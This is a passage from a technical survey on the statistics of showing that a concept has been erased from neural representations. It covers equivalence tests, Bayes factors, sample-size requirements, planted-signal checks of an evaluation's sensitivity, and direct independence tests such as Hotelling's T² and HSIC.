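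A researcher who reports only the tightest margin hasn't committed to anything in advance, and can easily describe whatever number comes out as small. It seems best to fix a margin beforehand and report the tightest one as well. *Making two action heads agree* does both.

### Testing several probes

Researchers should try many probes on an edited representation, and whether they need to correct for this depends on the claim.

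Suppose a researcher trains ten probes and claims that the vectors still contain the concept because at least one probe beat chance. Under the null hypothesis, all ten are at chance. If their errors are also unrelated, the probability that at least one reaches p ≤ 0.05 is about 40%. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of probes, so at least one of the ten would have to reach p ≤ 0.005.

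Now suppose the researcher wants to claim that all ten probes are within three points of chance. The null hypothesis is that at least one probe is outside that margin. The researcher makes the claim only if all ten probes pass their equivalence tests. If the claim is false, a probe outside the margin must have passed, which happens at most 5% of the time. The researcher therefore doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, however many probes there are. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and TOST is an example with two hypotheses.

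The same reasoning bounds the best probe's accuracy more tightly than the previous section's correction, which widened all ten intervals. To bound only the most accurate probe, the researcher can take the largest of the ten uncorrected upper ends. The most accurate probe's own upper end is too low at most 5% of the time, and the largest one is at least as high. For an earlier section's list of a million fixed classifiers, this lowers the bound on the best true accuracy from 56.9% to 53.5%.

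If every probe must pass, clean representations will often fail. On vectors with no signal, one probe tested on 2,400 examples passes with a three-point margin about 80% of the time, but ten probes with unrelated errors would all pass only about 11% of the time. Researchers therefore have a reason to leave out probes that fail, which would invalidate the claim, so they should choose both the probes and the margin before testing.

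The same rule applies to several measures of one classifier. Qi and colleagues chose one primary measure in advance, the share of trials in which a judge could pick the historical bug when shown it next to an inserted one. The two judges were right 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, with 90% intervals of 49.1% to 54.2% and 49.6% to 54.6%, so both passed the equivalence test. But one judge's interval for AUROC on the same task reached 0.553, just over the limit of 0.55. The results therefore support the claim about the primary measure, but not a claim that both judges were close to chance on every measure.

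Qi and colleagues also checked that their judges could do the task. They added conspicuous oddities, such as unnecessary helper functions, to 100 of the inserted bugs, and the judges then picked the historical bug 92.0% and 84.5% of the time. This shows that the judges could do the task when the difference was obvious, but not that they would notice a subtle one. Checking a test with a planted concept signal has the same weakness if the signal is much stronger than the leakage that matters.

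### Bayes factors

The main alternative to an equivalence test is a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For a null hypothesis H<sub>0</sub> and an alternative H<sub>1</sub>,

$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid H_0)}{P(\text{data}\mid H_1)}.$$

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as probable under the null hypothesis as under the alternative. Multiplying the prior odds of the null hypothesis by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the data. A value near 1 means that the data barely favor either hypothesis, so a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of absence from a lack of evidence. By convention, 3 counts as substantial evidence and 10 as strong.

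To calculate it, the researcher must say how large the leakage would probably be if there were any. Pawel and colleagues use a normal distribution for this. If it has mean zero and standard deviation s, the observed leakage is x and its standard error is σ, then

$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}}\ \exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x^2}{\sigma^2}-\frac{x^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}\right)\right].$$

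In the running example, x is 1.0 point and σ is 1.02 points. The result depends strongly on s:

| Typical leakage expected under H<sub>1</sub> (s) | BF<sub>01</sub> |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.1 |
| 2 points | 1.5 |
| 5 points | 3.2 |
| 10 points | 6.1 |
| 20 points | 12.2 |

The same 1,224 correct answers can be no evidence or strong evidence of absence, depending on how much leakage the researcher assumed beforehand that a failed erasure would leave. One point of leakage is reassuring to a researcher who expects 20, but tells someone worried about leaks of one or two points almost nothing. In the experiments of Avitan and colleagues, nonlinear probes measured about 19 points of leakage on average after LEACE, so a wide distribution over expected leakage is defensible for a linear eraser tested with a nonlinear probe. It would be a poor choice for a method designed to remove nonlinear information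 too, because any remaining leak is likely to be small.

In the cancer biology data, only one of the 15 pairs had a Bayes factor above 3 in both studies. Pawel and colleagues found that raising the count to 11 pairs would require a prior standard deviation of almost 20, on a scale where 0.8 is a large effect.

The two methods can disagree even with plentiful data, because the Bayes factor here tests whether the effect is exactly zero, while the equivalence test checks whether it is small. Three of the 15 effects came from one experiment with 514 samples in the original and 1,153 in the repeat. The data were incompatible with a zero effect but compatible with an effect inside the margin. Similarly, in the third row of the earlier table, with 122,400 correct answers out of 240,000 and s = 5 points, the Bayes factor favours leakage by a factor of more than 10<sup>19</sup>, but an equivalence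 test with a two-point margin passes easily.

Pawel and colleagues decline to call either method better, since they address different questions. But for erasure, exactly zero leakage is rarely plausible. An eraser fitted on a finite sample leaves the population means slightly different, as the example with 7,200 fitting examples showed, so with enough data the Bayes factor will nearly always favour leakage. In practice, the question is how large the leak is, which a Bayesian can address directly by calculating the probability that the leakage lies within the margin. With s = 5 points and no special weight on exactly zero, the running example gives about 98% for a margin of three points and 85% for two.

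## How much data a claim of absence requires

In the running example, the probe passed an equivalence test with a margin of three points and failed one with a margin of two. Even a representation with no information about the concept would fail the stricter test about three times in four, because 2,400 test examples are too few for a two-point margin. The required number of test examples depends on the margin and on how the examples are grouped. The probe also needs enough training data to learn whatever the vectors contain, and this often takes many more examples than the test does.

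### The test set

Suppose that the two classes are balanced and the probe's true accuracy is exactly 50%. The standard error of its observed accuracy is 0.5/√n. To pass an equivalence test at the 5% level, the observed accuracy must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits of the margin δ. An unbiased measurement falls within 1.645 standard errors of the true value 90% of the time. The test therefore has 90% power if the margin has room for both distances:

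$$\delta = 2 \times 1.645 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{1.645^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.71}{\delta^2}.$$

After a real erasure, true accuracy is rarely exactly 50%. If the true leakage is λ, the distance to the nearer limit shrinks to δ − λ, and 90% power requires roughly 2.14/(δ − λ)² examples once λ is a sizeable part of the margin. The table gives both cases, along with the number of examples an ordinary one-sided test needs for 80% power to detect a leak as large as the margin.

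| Margin δ | Equivalence test, true accuracy 50% | Equivalence test, true leakage half the margin | Ordinary test, true leakage equal to δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,080 | 3,430 | 620 |
| 2 points | 6,760 | 21,400 | 3,860 |
| 1 point | 27,100 | 85,600 | 15,500 |
| 0.5 points | 108,000 | 343,000 | 61,800 |

Halving the margin of an equivalence test quadruples the number of test examples it requires. Avitan and colleagues would have needed at least 108,000 test examples per concept to support their half-point rule with such a test, 45 times as many as they used.

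These numbers are for one probe, balanced classes and independent examples, all of which reduce the number of examples needed. If ten probes with unrelated errors must all pass, a 90% chance that they do takes 4.42/δ² examples, or about 11,000 for a margin of two percentage points (δ = 0.02). For a concept that only 5% of examples have, the margin should apply to the difference between the probe's departure rates in the two classes. Most of the noise in that difference comes from the rare class, so matching the precision of a balanced test takes about five times as many examples.

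Grouping can increase the amount of data required more than either of these factors. The earlier test set had 2,400 tweets by 24 authors, but with a correlation of 0.2 between tweets by the same author, it provided only as much information as about 115 independent examples. No score on such a test set could support a claim of absence with a margin narrower than 7.7 points. Reaching 90% power for a two-point margin would take about 1,400 authors with 100 tweets each.

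Beleites and colleagues concluded that a much smaller number, 75 to 100 independent test cases, is usually enough for a good but not perfect classifier. They wanted to show that a classifier works, and 100 cases can distinguish 90% accuracy from 70%. With 100 cases, a test for absence that uses a probe on a clean representation has 90% power only if the margin is at least 16 percentage points.

### What an ordinary test could have found

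The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a test can detect with a stated power. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard errors. With 2,400 balanced test examples, this is 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, so the test in the running example would miss a probe with 52.5% true accuracy one time in five.

A power calculation is useful before an experiment, but it can't replace the confidence interval afterwards. The same test has 90% power against three points of leakage, but a non-significant result would not necessarily rule out leakage that large. If the probe had classified 1,240 examples correctly, or 51.7%, the p-value would be 0.051, which is not significant, and the 90% confidence interval would reach 53.3%, more than three points above chance.

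Calculating power from the observed result adds no information, because this "observed power" is only the p-value on a different scale. In the running example, the probability of reaching significance if the true leakage were the observed one point is 25%. A one-sided p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) advise against this calculation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a study of statistical power in language processing research. The toolkit in *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) makes better use of power by estimating the test set size before an experiment. Its retrospective option, which resamples the observed scores, is open to the same objection.

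Small test sets also exaggerate the size of the slight leaks that researchers find. With 2,400 examples, a probe must score at least 51.7% to be significant. A true leak of one point will therefore appear to be at least 1.7 points whenever the test detects it.

Researchers can use less test data by testing AUROC instead of accuracy. If the two classes' scores follow bell curves that lie close together, a test on AUROC needs about two thirds as many examples for the same power. With 2,400 examples, its minimum detectable effect corresponds to 2.1 points of accuracy, compared with 2.5 for a test on accuracy.

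### The probe's training set

The sample sizes given so far concern the accuracy of one trained probe. A larger test set does not reduce the training gap, which depends on how much data the probe is trained on.

For one simple probe, Fisher's linear discriminant, the effect of training data has a formula. Suppose that each class follows a normal distribution with the same known covariance. Let Ψ be the distance between the class means in standard deviations, after rescaling so that all directions vary equally, and let n now be the number of training examples per class. The best possible linear rule is then right with probability Φ(Ψ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Ramdas and colleagues use a result from earlier statistical work for the expected error E of the trained rule:

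$$E = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Psi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{2d}{n\Psi^2}}}\right)$$

The result is exact in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. The extra factor is the cosine of the angle between the probe's estimated direction and the true one, so it measures how well the probe has learned the right direction. The probe estimates the difference between the class means, with a random error of variance 2/n in each coordinate. Over d coordinates, these errors form a vector of length √(2d/n), nearly at right angles to the true difference, which has length Ψ.

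If d = 768 and the best linear rule could recover the concept from the representation 55% of the time, Ψ is 0.251. With 2,000 training examples per class, the random error has length 0.876, about three and a half times the signal. The factor is then 0.28, and the expected accuracy is 51.4%. The table gives the formula's results for this leak and two larger ones.

| Training examples per class | Best linear accuracy 55% | Best linear accuracy 60% | Best linear accuracy 70% |
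|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50.7% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| 2,000 | 51.4% | 55.0% | 65.6% |
| 3,600 | 51.8% | 56.2% | 67.2% |
| 10,000 | 52.7% | 57.9% | 68.8% |
| 43,000 | 54.0% | 59.4% | 69.7% |

A mostly successful erasure leaves small leaks of concept information, which are the hardest to learn. When the best possible accuracy is 55%, a classifier needs 43,000 examples per class to reach 54%.

The running example has a typical design, with 7,200 training examples (3,600 per class) and 2,400 test examples. If the vectors contain a five-point linear leak, the probe will have a true accuracy of about 51.8%, and the ordinary test will detect the leak 55% of the time. An equivalence test with a three-point margin will pass about 32% of the time, although the leak is larger than the margin. With 100,000 test examples, it would pass almost every time, because the probe's true accuracy is within three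 points of chance.

Given the sizes of both data sets, this design has at least an 80% chance of detecting a linear leak only if the best linear rule reaches about 56% accuracy or more. The minimum detectable effect is 2.5 points for the probe but six points for the representation. The six-point figure is the relevant one for a claim of absence, because that claim is about the representation.

#### How far to trust the formula

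The formula overstates the probe's expected accuracy because it assumes the covariance is known. In practice, the probe has to estimate the covariance from the same training examples, which adds error. For normal data, this multiplies the cosine factor by √(1 − d/2n). Expected accuracy falls from 51.4% to 51.2% with 2,000 examples per class, and from 50.7% to 50.3% with 500. Probes that estimate the covariance therefore need more data than the table indicates, particularly when n is not much larger than d.

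The formula assumes normality and could be wrong. If the classes differ in only a few coordinates, a probe that favours sparse solutions can detect the difference with far fewer examples. If they differ in shape but not in mean, the formula gives no signal, though a nonlinear probe might find a strong one.

A researcher could avoid these assumptions by training the probe on increasing amounts of data and checking whether its accuracy levels off, but the size of the test set is again a limitation. Beleites and colleagues worked with up to 25 training cases per class and found that random error from an equally small test set can completely mask the learning curve. The same problem occurs here with larger samples. Between 2,000 and 3,600 examples per class, the table's first column rises by 0.4 points, while the standard error with 2,400 test examples is 1 point. The curve would look flat even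 though the probe had recovered less than half of the leak.

#### Dividing a fixed number of examples

For weak signals, the probe's expected lead over chance grows with the square root of the training set size, and the measurement's precision grows with the square root of the test set size. Power therefore depends on the product of the two sizes, which for a given total is largest when they are equal. With 9,600 examples and the five-point leak above, a split of 7,200 for training and 2,400 for testing gives 55% power, while an even split gives 67%. Reaching 80% takes about 11,600 examples, evenly split.

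An even split between training and test data is better for detecting a faint leak than the usual large training set, which suits settings where the goal is a good classifier. Ramdas and colleagues analyse this even split and find that the test falls short of the best possible power for its data only by a constant factor. That shortfall is one reason to consider the direct tests in the next section. The eraser also needs its own share of the examples, as explained in the section on shuffled labels.

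### Signals that only some examples carry

Both calculations assume that every example carries the same faint trace. A leak may instead be strong in a few examples and missing from the rest. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out what this does to an audit. In their model, a fraction α of texts carry a marker of the concept, such as "he" or "she", and the others are neutral. Among marked texts, the classes lie s standard deviations apart, and neutral texts sit midway between them. The best possible AUROC is then

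$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

The three terms correspond to the pairs that AUROC compares, in which both texts, only one, or neither is marked. If neither is marked, the ranking is random. When the signal is weak, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about (2.05 × 2.49/(sα))² test examples, where α is the fraction of texts that are marked. If s is 1, the best rule is right 69% of the time on marked texts, and the exact law gives about 2,700 test examples when 10% of texts are marked and about 10,900 when 5% are.

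Hai and Li tested linear probes on six language models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). When every sentence named the group, the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations. When only 30% of 300 sentences named it, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. With 300 examples, no test could reliably detect a signal present in fewer than about 5% to 6% of sentences, however much those sentences differed from the rest. Hai and Li argue that a null result below this threshold should be reported as "underpowered", not "unbiased", which seems right for erasure as well.

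Their experiments also show that training the probe increases the amount of data required. On synthetic data, trained probes needed a marked fraction 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold. This is equivalent to needing four to six times as much data, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of that fraction.

Flexible probes did worse at this scale. Across 72 settings with 300 examples each, a linear probe detected the signal in 69, a small neural network in 53 and a kernel method in 46. Hai and Li conclude that auditors shouldn't use nonlinear probes to make up for a weak audit. That advice fits their data, where the markers leave a strong linear signal, but it doesn't apply to vectors from a linear eraser, where any substantial leak is likely to be nonlinear. The results still show that a neural network's failure to detect a signal in a few hundred examples is poor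 evidence of absence.

They also ran their whole procedure on pure noise and found that the pooled cross-validated AUROC varied 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the standard formula predicts. To be safe, they multiply the standard error by 1.4, which nearly doubles the required sample. When they treated five random re-splits of the same data as independent, the false alarm rate was 22% to 37% instead of 5%. An equivalence test that used the same standard error would pass too easily, because that standard error is too small.

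### Power by simulation

Formulas become awkward when examples are grouped or several probes must pass. Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, in four steps:

1. Write down a process that generates data of the planned size with an assumed true effect.
2. Draw a simulated dataset and run the planned test on it.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count the proportion of runs in which the test is significant and the estimated effect has the right sign.

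Card and colleagues open with an example in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. The preference is statistically significant in more than 80% of samples of 100 people, but in only about 30% of samples of 25. Choosing a value for the true effect is hard, so they advise computing power for a range of values.

For a claim of absence, the researcher would simulate a clean representation and count how often the equivalence test passes, then simulate a leak as large as the margin and check that the test passes at most 5% of the time. To account for the grouping of tweets by author, the simulation can simply draw a success rate for each author, then draw that author's tweets.

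Card and colleagues applied the method to popular language benchmarks. On WNLI, a reading task with 147 test examples, the minimum detectable improvement over the best system was 5.3 points, but papers that claimed an improvement reported 1.7 points on average. On SST-2, which has 1,821 film review sentences, the minimum was 1.0 point and the average reported improvement was 0.6. They estimated that only 46% of the improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power.

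Those thresholds are too low for probes. On a test set the size of SST-2, the minimum detectable effect is 2.9 points for a probe against chance, compared with 1.0 for two strong systems. This is because only the examples on which two predictors disagree add noise. Two strong systems agree on most examples, while a probe on a balanced representation with no concept information disagrees with a constant guess about half the time.

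### A sizing rule based on a pilot study

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a procedure for estimating how much data a probing experiment needs. The researcher runs two probing set-ups on a small pilot dataset, for example the same probe on vectors from two language models, and records their accuracies R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>. A generalisation bound from learning theory limits how far a trained classifier's accuracy can fall short of the best in its family, given the number of training examples. The researcher sets this bound equal to half the observed difference, |R<sub>1</sub> − R<sub>2</sub>|/2, and solves for the number of training examples. If the validation and test sets are each a quarter the size of the training set, the full dataset needs 1.5 times that number.

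They checked the recommendations on sentence classification tasks, with power estimated by the simulation method of Card and colleagues:

| Comparison | Training examples that gave at least 80% power | Recommended training examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a language model, against a copy damaged by training on scrambled text | 1,024 | 17,000 to 50,000 |
| BERT against GloVe, an older set of word vectors | 16,384 | 158,000 to 4.6 million |
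| Linear probe against small neural network, both on BERT | more than 65,600 | 800,000 to 7.8 million |

The recommendations were sufficient in the first two rows, but they were unstable and much larger than necessary. The 4.6 million figure came from a pilot in which the two accuracies happened to differ by only 0.9 points.

The derivation also contains an error. The bound depends on the number of possible classifiers, which for a linear probe with 32-bit weights is 2<sup>32</sup> raised to the number of weights. The paper instead multiplies 2<sup>32</sup> by the number of weights. It reports that 40,000 examples bound the shortfall at five points for vectors of 4,096 dimensions, but with the correct count, the same bound requires about 73 million. The recommendations are therefore not guarantees, and their support comes from the simulations.

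A more basic problem for erasure is that the null hypothesis compares two probes rather than a probe with chance. McNemar's test uses the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. A researcher could use a constant guess as the second "probe", but the sizing rule would still fail because it divides by the square of the observed difference, so better erasure requires more data. The rule would require about 3.8 million training examples for the running example's one-point difference, and infinitely many for a difference of zero.

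Zhu and colleagues treat very small differences as a sign that the comparison has "collapsed", meaning that the two set-ups are equivalent and more data will not help. They conclude this for the third row of the table because 16,400 test examples did not give enough power to separate the probes. They are inferring absence from non-significance, and the pilot differences of 0.7 to 2.2 points could still reflect a real difference.

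### Planted signals

Every calculation above assumes something about the data or the probe. A more direct way to measure an evaluation's sensitivity is to add a concept signal of known strength to the erased vectors and check whether the evaluation detects it.

1. Fit the eraser on its own examples, apply it to the remaining ones, and leave it fixed from then on.
2. Assign random labels to the edited vectors, keeping all examples by one author together. This breaks any link that the eraser left, so the planted signal will be the only one.
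3. Choose a direction along which the vectors vary without any correlation with other directions, such as a principal component. Move the vectors with one label a small distance along it, and the others the same distance the opposite way.
4. Rerun the whole evaluation, including the data split, the probe's training and tuning, and the final test.
5. Repeat with fresh labels and directions, perhaps 100 times, and record how often the evaluation finds the signal.
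6. Do this for a series of strengths, starting at zero, and report the smallest one that the evaluation finds at least 80% of the time.

If the shifted classes are Ψ standard deviations apart and the data are roughly normal, the best possible accuracy on the planted signal is Φ(Ψ/2). A shift of 0.25 standard deviations gives 55%, and a shift of 0.51 gives 60%. Reporting the signal's strength as an accuracy lets readers compare it with the margin. The formula for the linear discriminant predicts that the running example's design would detect a signal 80% of the time when the signal's best possible accuracy is about 56%. Planting signals would show whether the actual probe does better or worse.

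The runs at zero signal strength measure the false alarm rate. A researcher planning an equivalence test should also count how often that test passes at each strength. If it passes more than 5% of the time when the signal is as large as the margin, a pass is weak evidence that the representation's signal is smaller than the margin.

With only 20 repeats, the threshold is very uncertain, because a detection rate of 16 out of 20 has a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. With 100 repeats, the interval for 80 successes is 71% to 87%. The direction of the planted signal can also make the result misleading. When LEACE removes a concept with two values, it leaves no variation along one direction. A signal planted there would be perfectly detectable however weak it was, so the evaluation would appear far more sensitive than it is.

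#### Published uses

Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, give the most detailed example for probes. They study image classifiers that record "routing" signals, such as which parts of the network handled an image, and ask whether these signals help predict the classifier's mistakes once its outputs are known. The usual method trains one probe on the outputs and another on the outputs plus the routing signals, then compares the two probes' losses.

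The first test covered the zero-strength case. It replaced the real record of mistakes with random draws that depended only on the classifier's confidence, so routing could add nothing. A small neural network probe still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 evaluations. These false gains arose because early stopping picked the version of the probe with the best validation accuracy, while the comparison used log loss. They disappeared when early stopping also used log loss.

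The repaired comparison had almost no power to detect a small signal. Liang and colleagues planted a signal of about 0.005 nats in two settings, and the comparison detected it in none of the 20 runs in either setting. A signal of that size can matter, because for a concept with two balanced values, it is what a classifier with a 55% chance of being right on every example would extract. A permutation test that redrew the routing signals from an estimated model of how they depend on the outputs detected the same signal in 11 of 20 runs in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other, with one false alarm in 40 runs. Without the planted signal, the repaired comparison's negative results would have looked like reliable evidence of absence.

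The original comparison shows why the zero-strength runs are necessary. In one setting, it detected planted signals in 16 of 20 runs, the 80% a researcher would hope for, but it also detected a gain in 11 of 20 runs with no planted signal.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) tests whether additional descriptors of a network during training help predict its response beyond conventional measurements. The test found nothing reliable, so the study added a known signal to the descriptors at strengths from 0.25 to 4 standard deviations. The signal became detectable at one standard deviation, where the proportion of placebo runs that did as well fell from about 0.20 to 0.016. On a common scale, this threshold was 0.710 and the real descriptors measured 0.092. The smallest signal the test detected was therefore about 7.7 times as strong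 as the effect measured in the real data, so the null result is little evidence that weaker signals are absent.

Other studies use a single strong positive control. Nadaf claims that a model's loss has no unusually flat direction, along which it would rise with the fourth power of distance instead of the second. The fitting procedure returned an exponent of 4.00 on a planted fourth-power example and about 2.00 on every real direction. One control is enough here because the two exponents are far apart. Ferrara trained a model to report changes to its own activations, to confirm that the evaluation could register such reports. Ferrara also tested linear probes on shuffled labels, and the 95th percentile of their scores was 12.5 points above chance. The probes scored far higher on the real labels, but this check could not have distinguished a five-point signal from no signal.

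None of these studies planted a signal in the output of an eraser. The method is easy to apply there, but it takes much more computation, since 100 repeats at six strengths require training 600 probes for each combination of model and concept.

#### Signals of another shape

A planted signal measures sensitivity only to similar signals, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* notes about its own calibration. The shift in step 3 moves the class means apart, which is the easiest kind of signal for a probe to learn. A linear eraser also removes this kind of signal, except for what remains because of error in its estimate of the means.

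Detecting a nonlinear signal may take far more data. Suppose the label depends on the product of two coordinates, as in the four-cluster example from the first section. There are 294,528 possible pairs among 768 coordinates, so a linear probe on all the products is in effect working in 294,528 dimensions. The formula for the linear discriminant depends on d and n only through their ratio, so a signal of equal strength would take about 380 times as many training examples. This is a rough guide, because products of coordinates are not normally distributed and a neural network may find the right pair with fewer examples. But an evaluation that reliably finds a 56% shift could easily miss a much stronger product signal.

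The researcher can plant signals of several shapes and report a threshold for each. For a linear eraser, sensible choices are a product of two coordinates, a difference in variance between the classes, and a strong shift confined to 5% of the examples. For an eraser that targets nonlinear information, the shapes need to come from outside the family it was fitted against. No list of shapes is complete, so a concept could survive in a form the researcher did not plant.

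## Testing independence directly, without a probe

A researcher who checks an erasure with a probe uses part of the labelled data to train the probe and the rest to score it. A direct test trains no probe and computes one statistic from all the edited vectors and their labels. This statistic tends to be larger when the vectors and labels are related, and the test compares it with the values expected under independence.

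### Comparing class means

A representation linearly guards a concept exactly when its class means are equal, so a direct test for linear information can compare the means. The classic choice is Hotelling's T², from 1931. With n examples per class, class averages x̄<sub>1</sub> and x̄<sub>0</sub>, and an estimate S of the covariance within classes,

$$T^2 = \frac{n}{2}\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_0)^\top S^{-1}(\bar x_1-\bar x_0).$$

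The matrix S<sup>−1</sup> rescales the vectors so that differences are measured relative to the variance in each direction. If the population means are equal and n is much larger than d, T² averages about d, with a standard deviation of about √(2d), or 39 for d = 768. If the population means are Ψ standard deviations apart, T² is larger by nΨ²/2 on average.

For the five-point linear leak from the previous section, the best linear rule is right 55% of the time and Ψ is 0.251. With 2,000 examples per class, the leak adds 63 to T². A test at the 5% level detects a leak only when T² is about 65 above its no-leak average, so it finds this one in roughly half of all samples. Ramdas and colleagues give a formula for the best power any test can guarantee in this setting, assuming normal data with a known covariance. For weak signals, it is Φ(nΨ²/√(8d) − 1.645), which is 49% here.

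T² can also detect a problem that the usual check misses. In an earlier example, an eraser fitted on 7,200 examples left the population means 0.65 standard deviations apart, but a linear probe trained on the same 7,200 examples scored 50%. T² computed on just the 2,400 test examples would detect the difference almost every time. The researcher can't use the fitting examples, because LEACE makes their class means exactly equal, so T² is zero. LEACE also leaves no variation along one direction, so S has no inverse until the researcher drops that direction.

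#### When there are too few examples

In 768 dimensions, S has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. With N examples in total, the estimation error multiplies the signal term in the power formula by about √(1 − d/N). This reduces the signal by 10% at 4,000 examples and by 80% at 800. Ramdas and colleagues recount a 1996 result that the power of T² falls to the false alarm rate as d approaches the sample size. With fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse.

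High-dimensional variants of T² avoid inverting S. One drops S and uses the squared distance between the class means. Another keeps only the variance of each coordinate and ignores the correlations, and a third shrinks S towards a simpler matrix. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found that these variants do well when the classes differ along high-variance directions, but that tests using the full covariance do better when the difference lies along low-variance ones. After a linear erasure fitted on separate data, the remaining difference between the class means is sampling error, which is about the same size in every direction relative to the variance. This favours the full T² if there are enough examples to estimate S.

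### What counting correct answers costs

Testing a linear discriminant's held-out accuracy instead increases the required sample size only by a constant factor, because that size depends on the number of dimensions and the signal strength in the same way as for the best direct test. When half the examples are held out, Ramdas and colleagues' weak-signal formula for the accuracy test's power is Φ(nΨ²/√(16πd) − 1.645). In the example above, this gives 16%, compared with 49% for the direct test.

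The 16% figure underestimates the power because the derivation doubles the variance of the held-out accuracy. The accuracy averages over n test examples, n/2 from each class, but the paper uses the variance for n/2 examples. With the correct variance, the power is about 23%, and an accuracy test needs √π, or about 1.8, times as many examples as the best direct test. To detect the five-point leak with 80% power, the accuracy test needs about 11,600 examples and the direct test needs 6,500.

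Rosenblatt and colleagues put the factor much higher, at 2π (about 6.3), using the formulas of Ramdas and colleagues as printed. They squared the ratio from those formulas, applying a theorem for tests whose power depends on the square root of the sample size. In these formulas, power depends on the sample size itself, so the ratio should not be squared. Even the uncorrected formulas give a factor of only √(2π), or about 2.5.

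Their simulations do not depend on this deduction. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 40 examples in 23 dimensions and about 20 examples per class, and ran each test as a permutation test. Tests on the means generally had more power than tests on accuracy, especially for medium-strength signals. Replacing the normal noise with heavy-tailed noise narrowed the gap but did not close it. One cause is that accuracy on 40 examples can take only about 40 different values, so small changes in the data often leave it unchanged. This matters much less with thousands of examples, but holding data out still reduces power.

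They also reanalysed brain scans of about 200 people who had listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. For each small region of the brain, they tested whether activity differed between the two kinds of sound. The test on means found a difference in 1,232 regions and the accuracy test in 441, with 399 found by both. Someone who took a negative accuracy test as evidence of absence would have ruled out a difference in 833 regions where the test on means found one.

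A researcher can recover some of the lost power while keeping the classifier. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) shows that a regression statistic built on the linear discriminant has the same power as T² against small differences in large samples. In the paper's simulations, accuracy tests based on the same discriminant had less power.

For the running example, with 9,600 examples in total and the eraser fitted on other data, T² has about 96% power against the five-point leak, compared with 55% for the probe. But T² does not measure leakage in units comparable with a margin, and it detects only differences in means.

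### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

To detect other kinds of dependence, most researchers use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Let k be a kernel for vectors and ℓ one for labels, and let (X, Z), (X′, Z′) and (X″, Z″) be independent examples. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')\,\ell(Z,Z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z,Z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')\,\ell(Z,Z'')].$$

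If vectors and labels are independent, each expectation splits into the same product and the sum is zero. To estimate HSIC from N examples, the researcher scores every pair of vectors and every pair of labels, which gives two N × N tables. Subtracting the row and column averages from each table and adding back its overall average gives centred scores k̃<sub>ij</sub> and ℓ̃<sub>ij</sub>, and the estimate is

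$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde k_{ij}\,\tilde\ell_{ij}.$$

For two balanced classes, with a label score of 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between the average similarity of same-class pairs and that of different-class pairs. So it is positive when vectors are, on average, more similar to vectors of their own class than to those of the other class.

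The estimate is slightly positive even on independent data, so the researcher compares it with the estimates from shuffled labels. Each shuffle rearranges the label table and leaves the vector table unchanged, so 500 shuffles take far less compute than retraining a probe 500 times. The conditions from the section on shuffled labels, such as fitting the eraser on separate examples, still apply.

#### Kernel and bandwidth

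The kernel determines which signals HSIC can detect. If k is the dot product of two vectors, HSIC compares only the class means, so it is zero in the four-cluster example from the first section. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, note that the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), does not have this limitation. It is "characteristic", meaning that HSIC is zero only when the vectors and labels are independent, provided the label kernel also distinguishes the classes.

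That guarantee concerns the population, and the sample size needed to detect a signal depends heavily on the bandwidth σ, the distance over which two vectors count as similar. With the four clusters at (±1, ±1), HSIC is 0.093 for σ = 1 but 0.00005 for σ = 10, because all the points look alike at the larger scale. Position determines the label completely in both cases. If σ is much too small, no two points count as similar and the signal disappears again.

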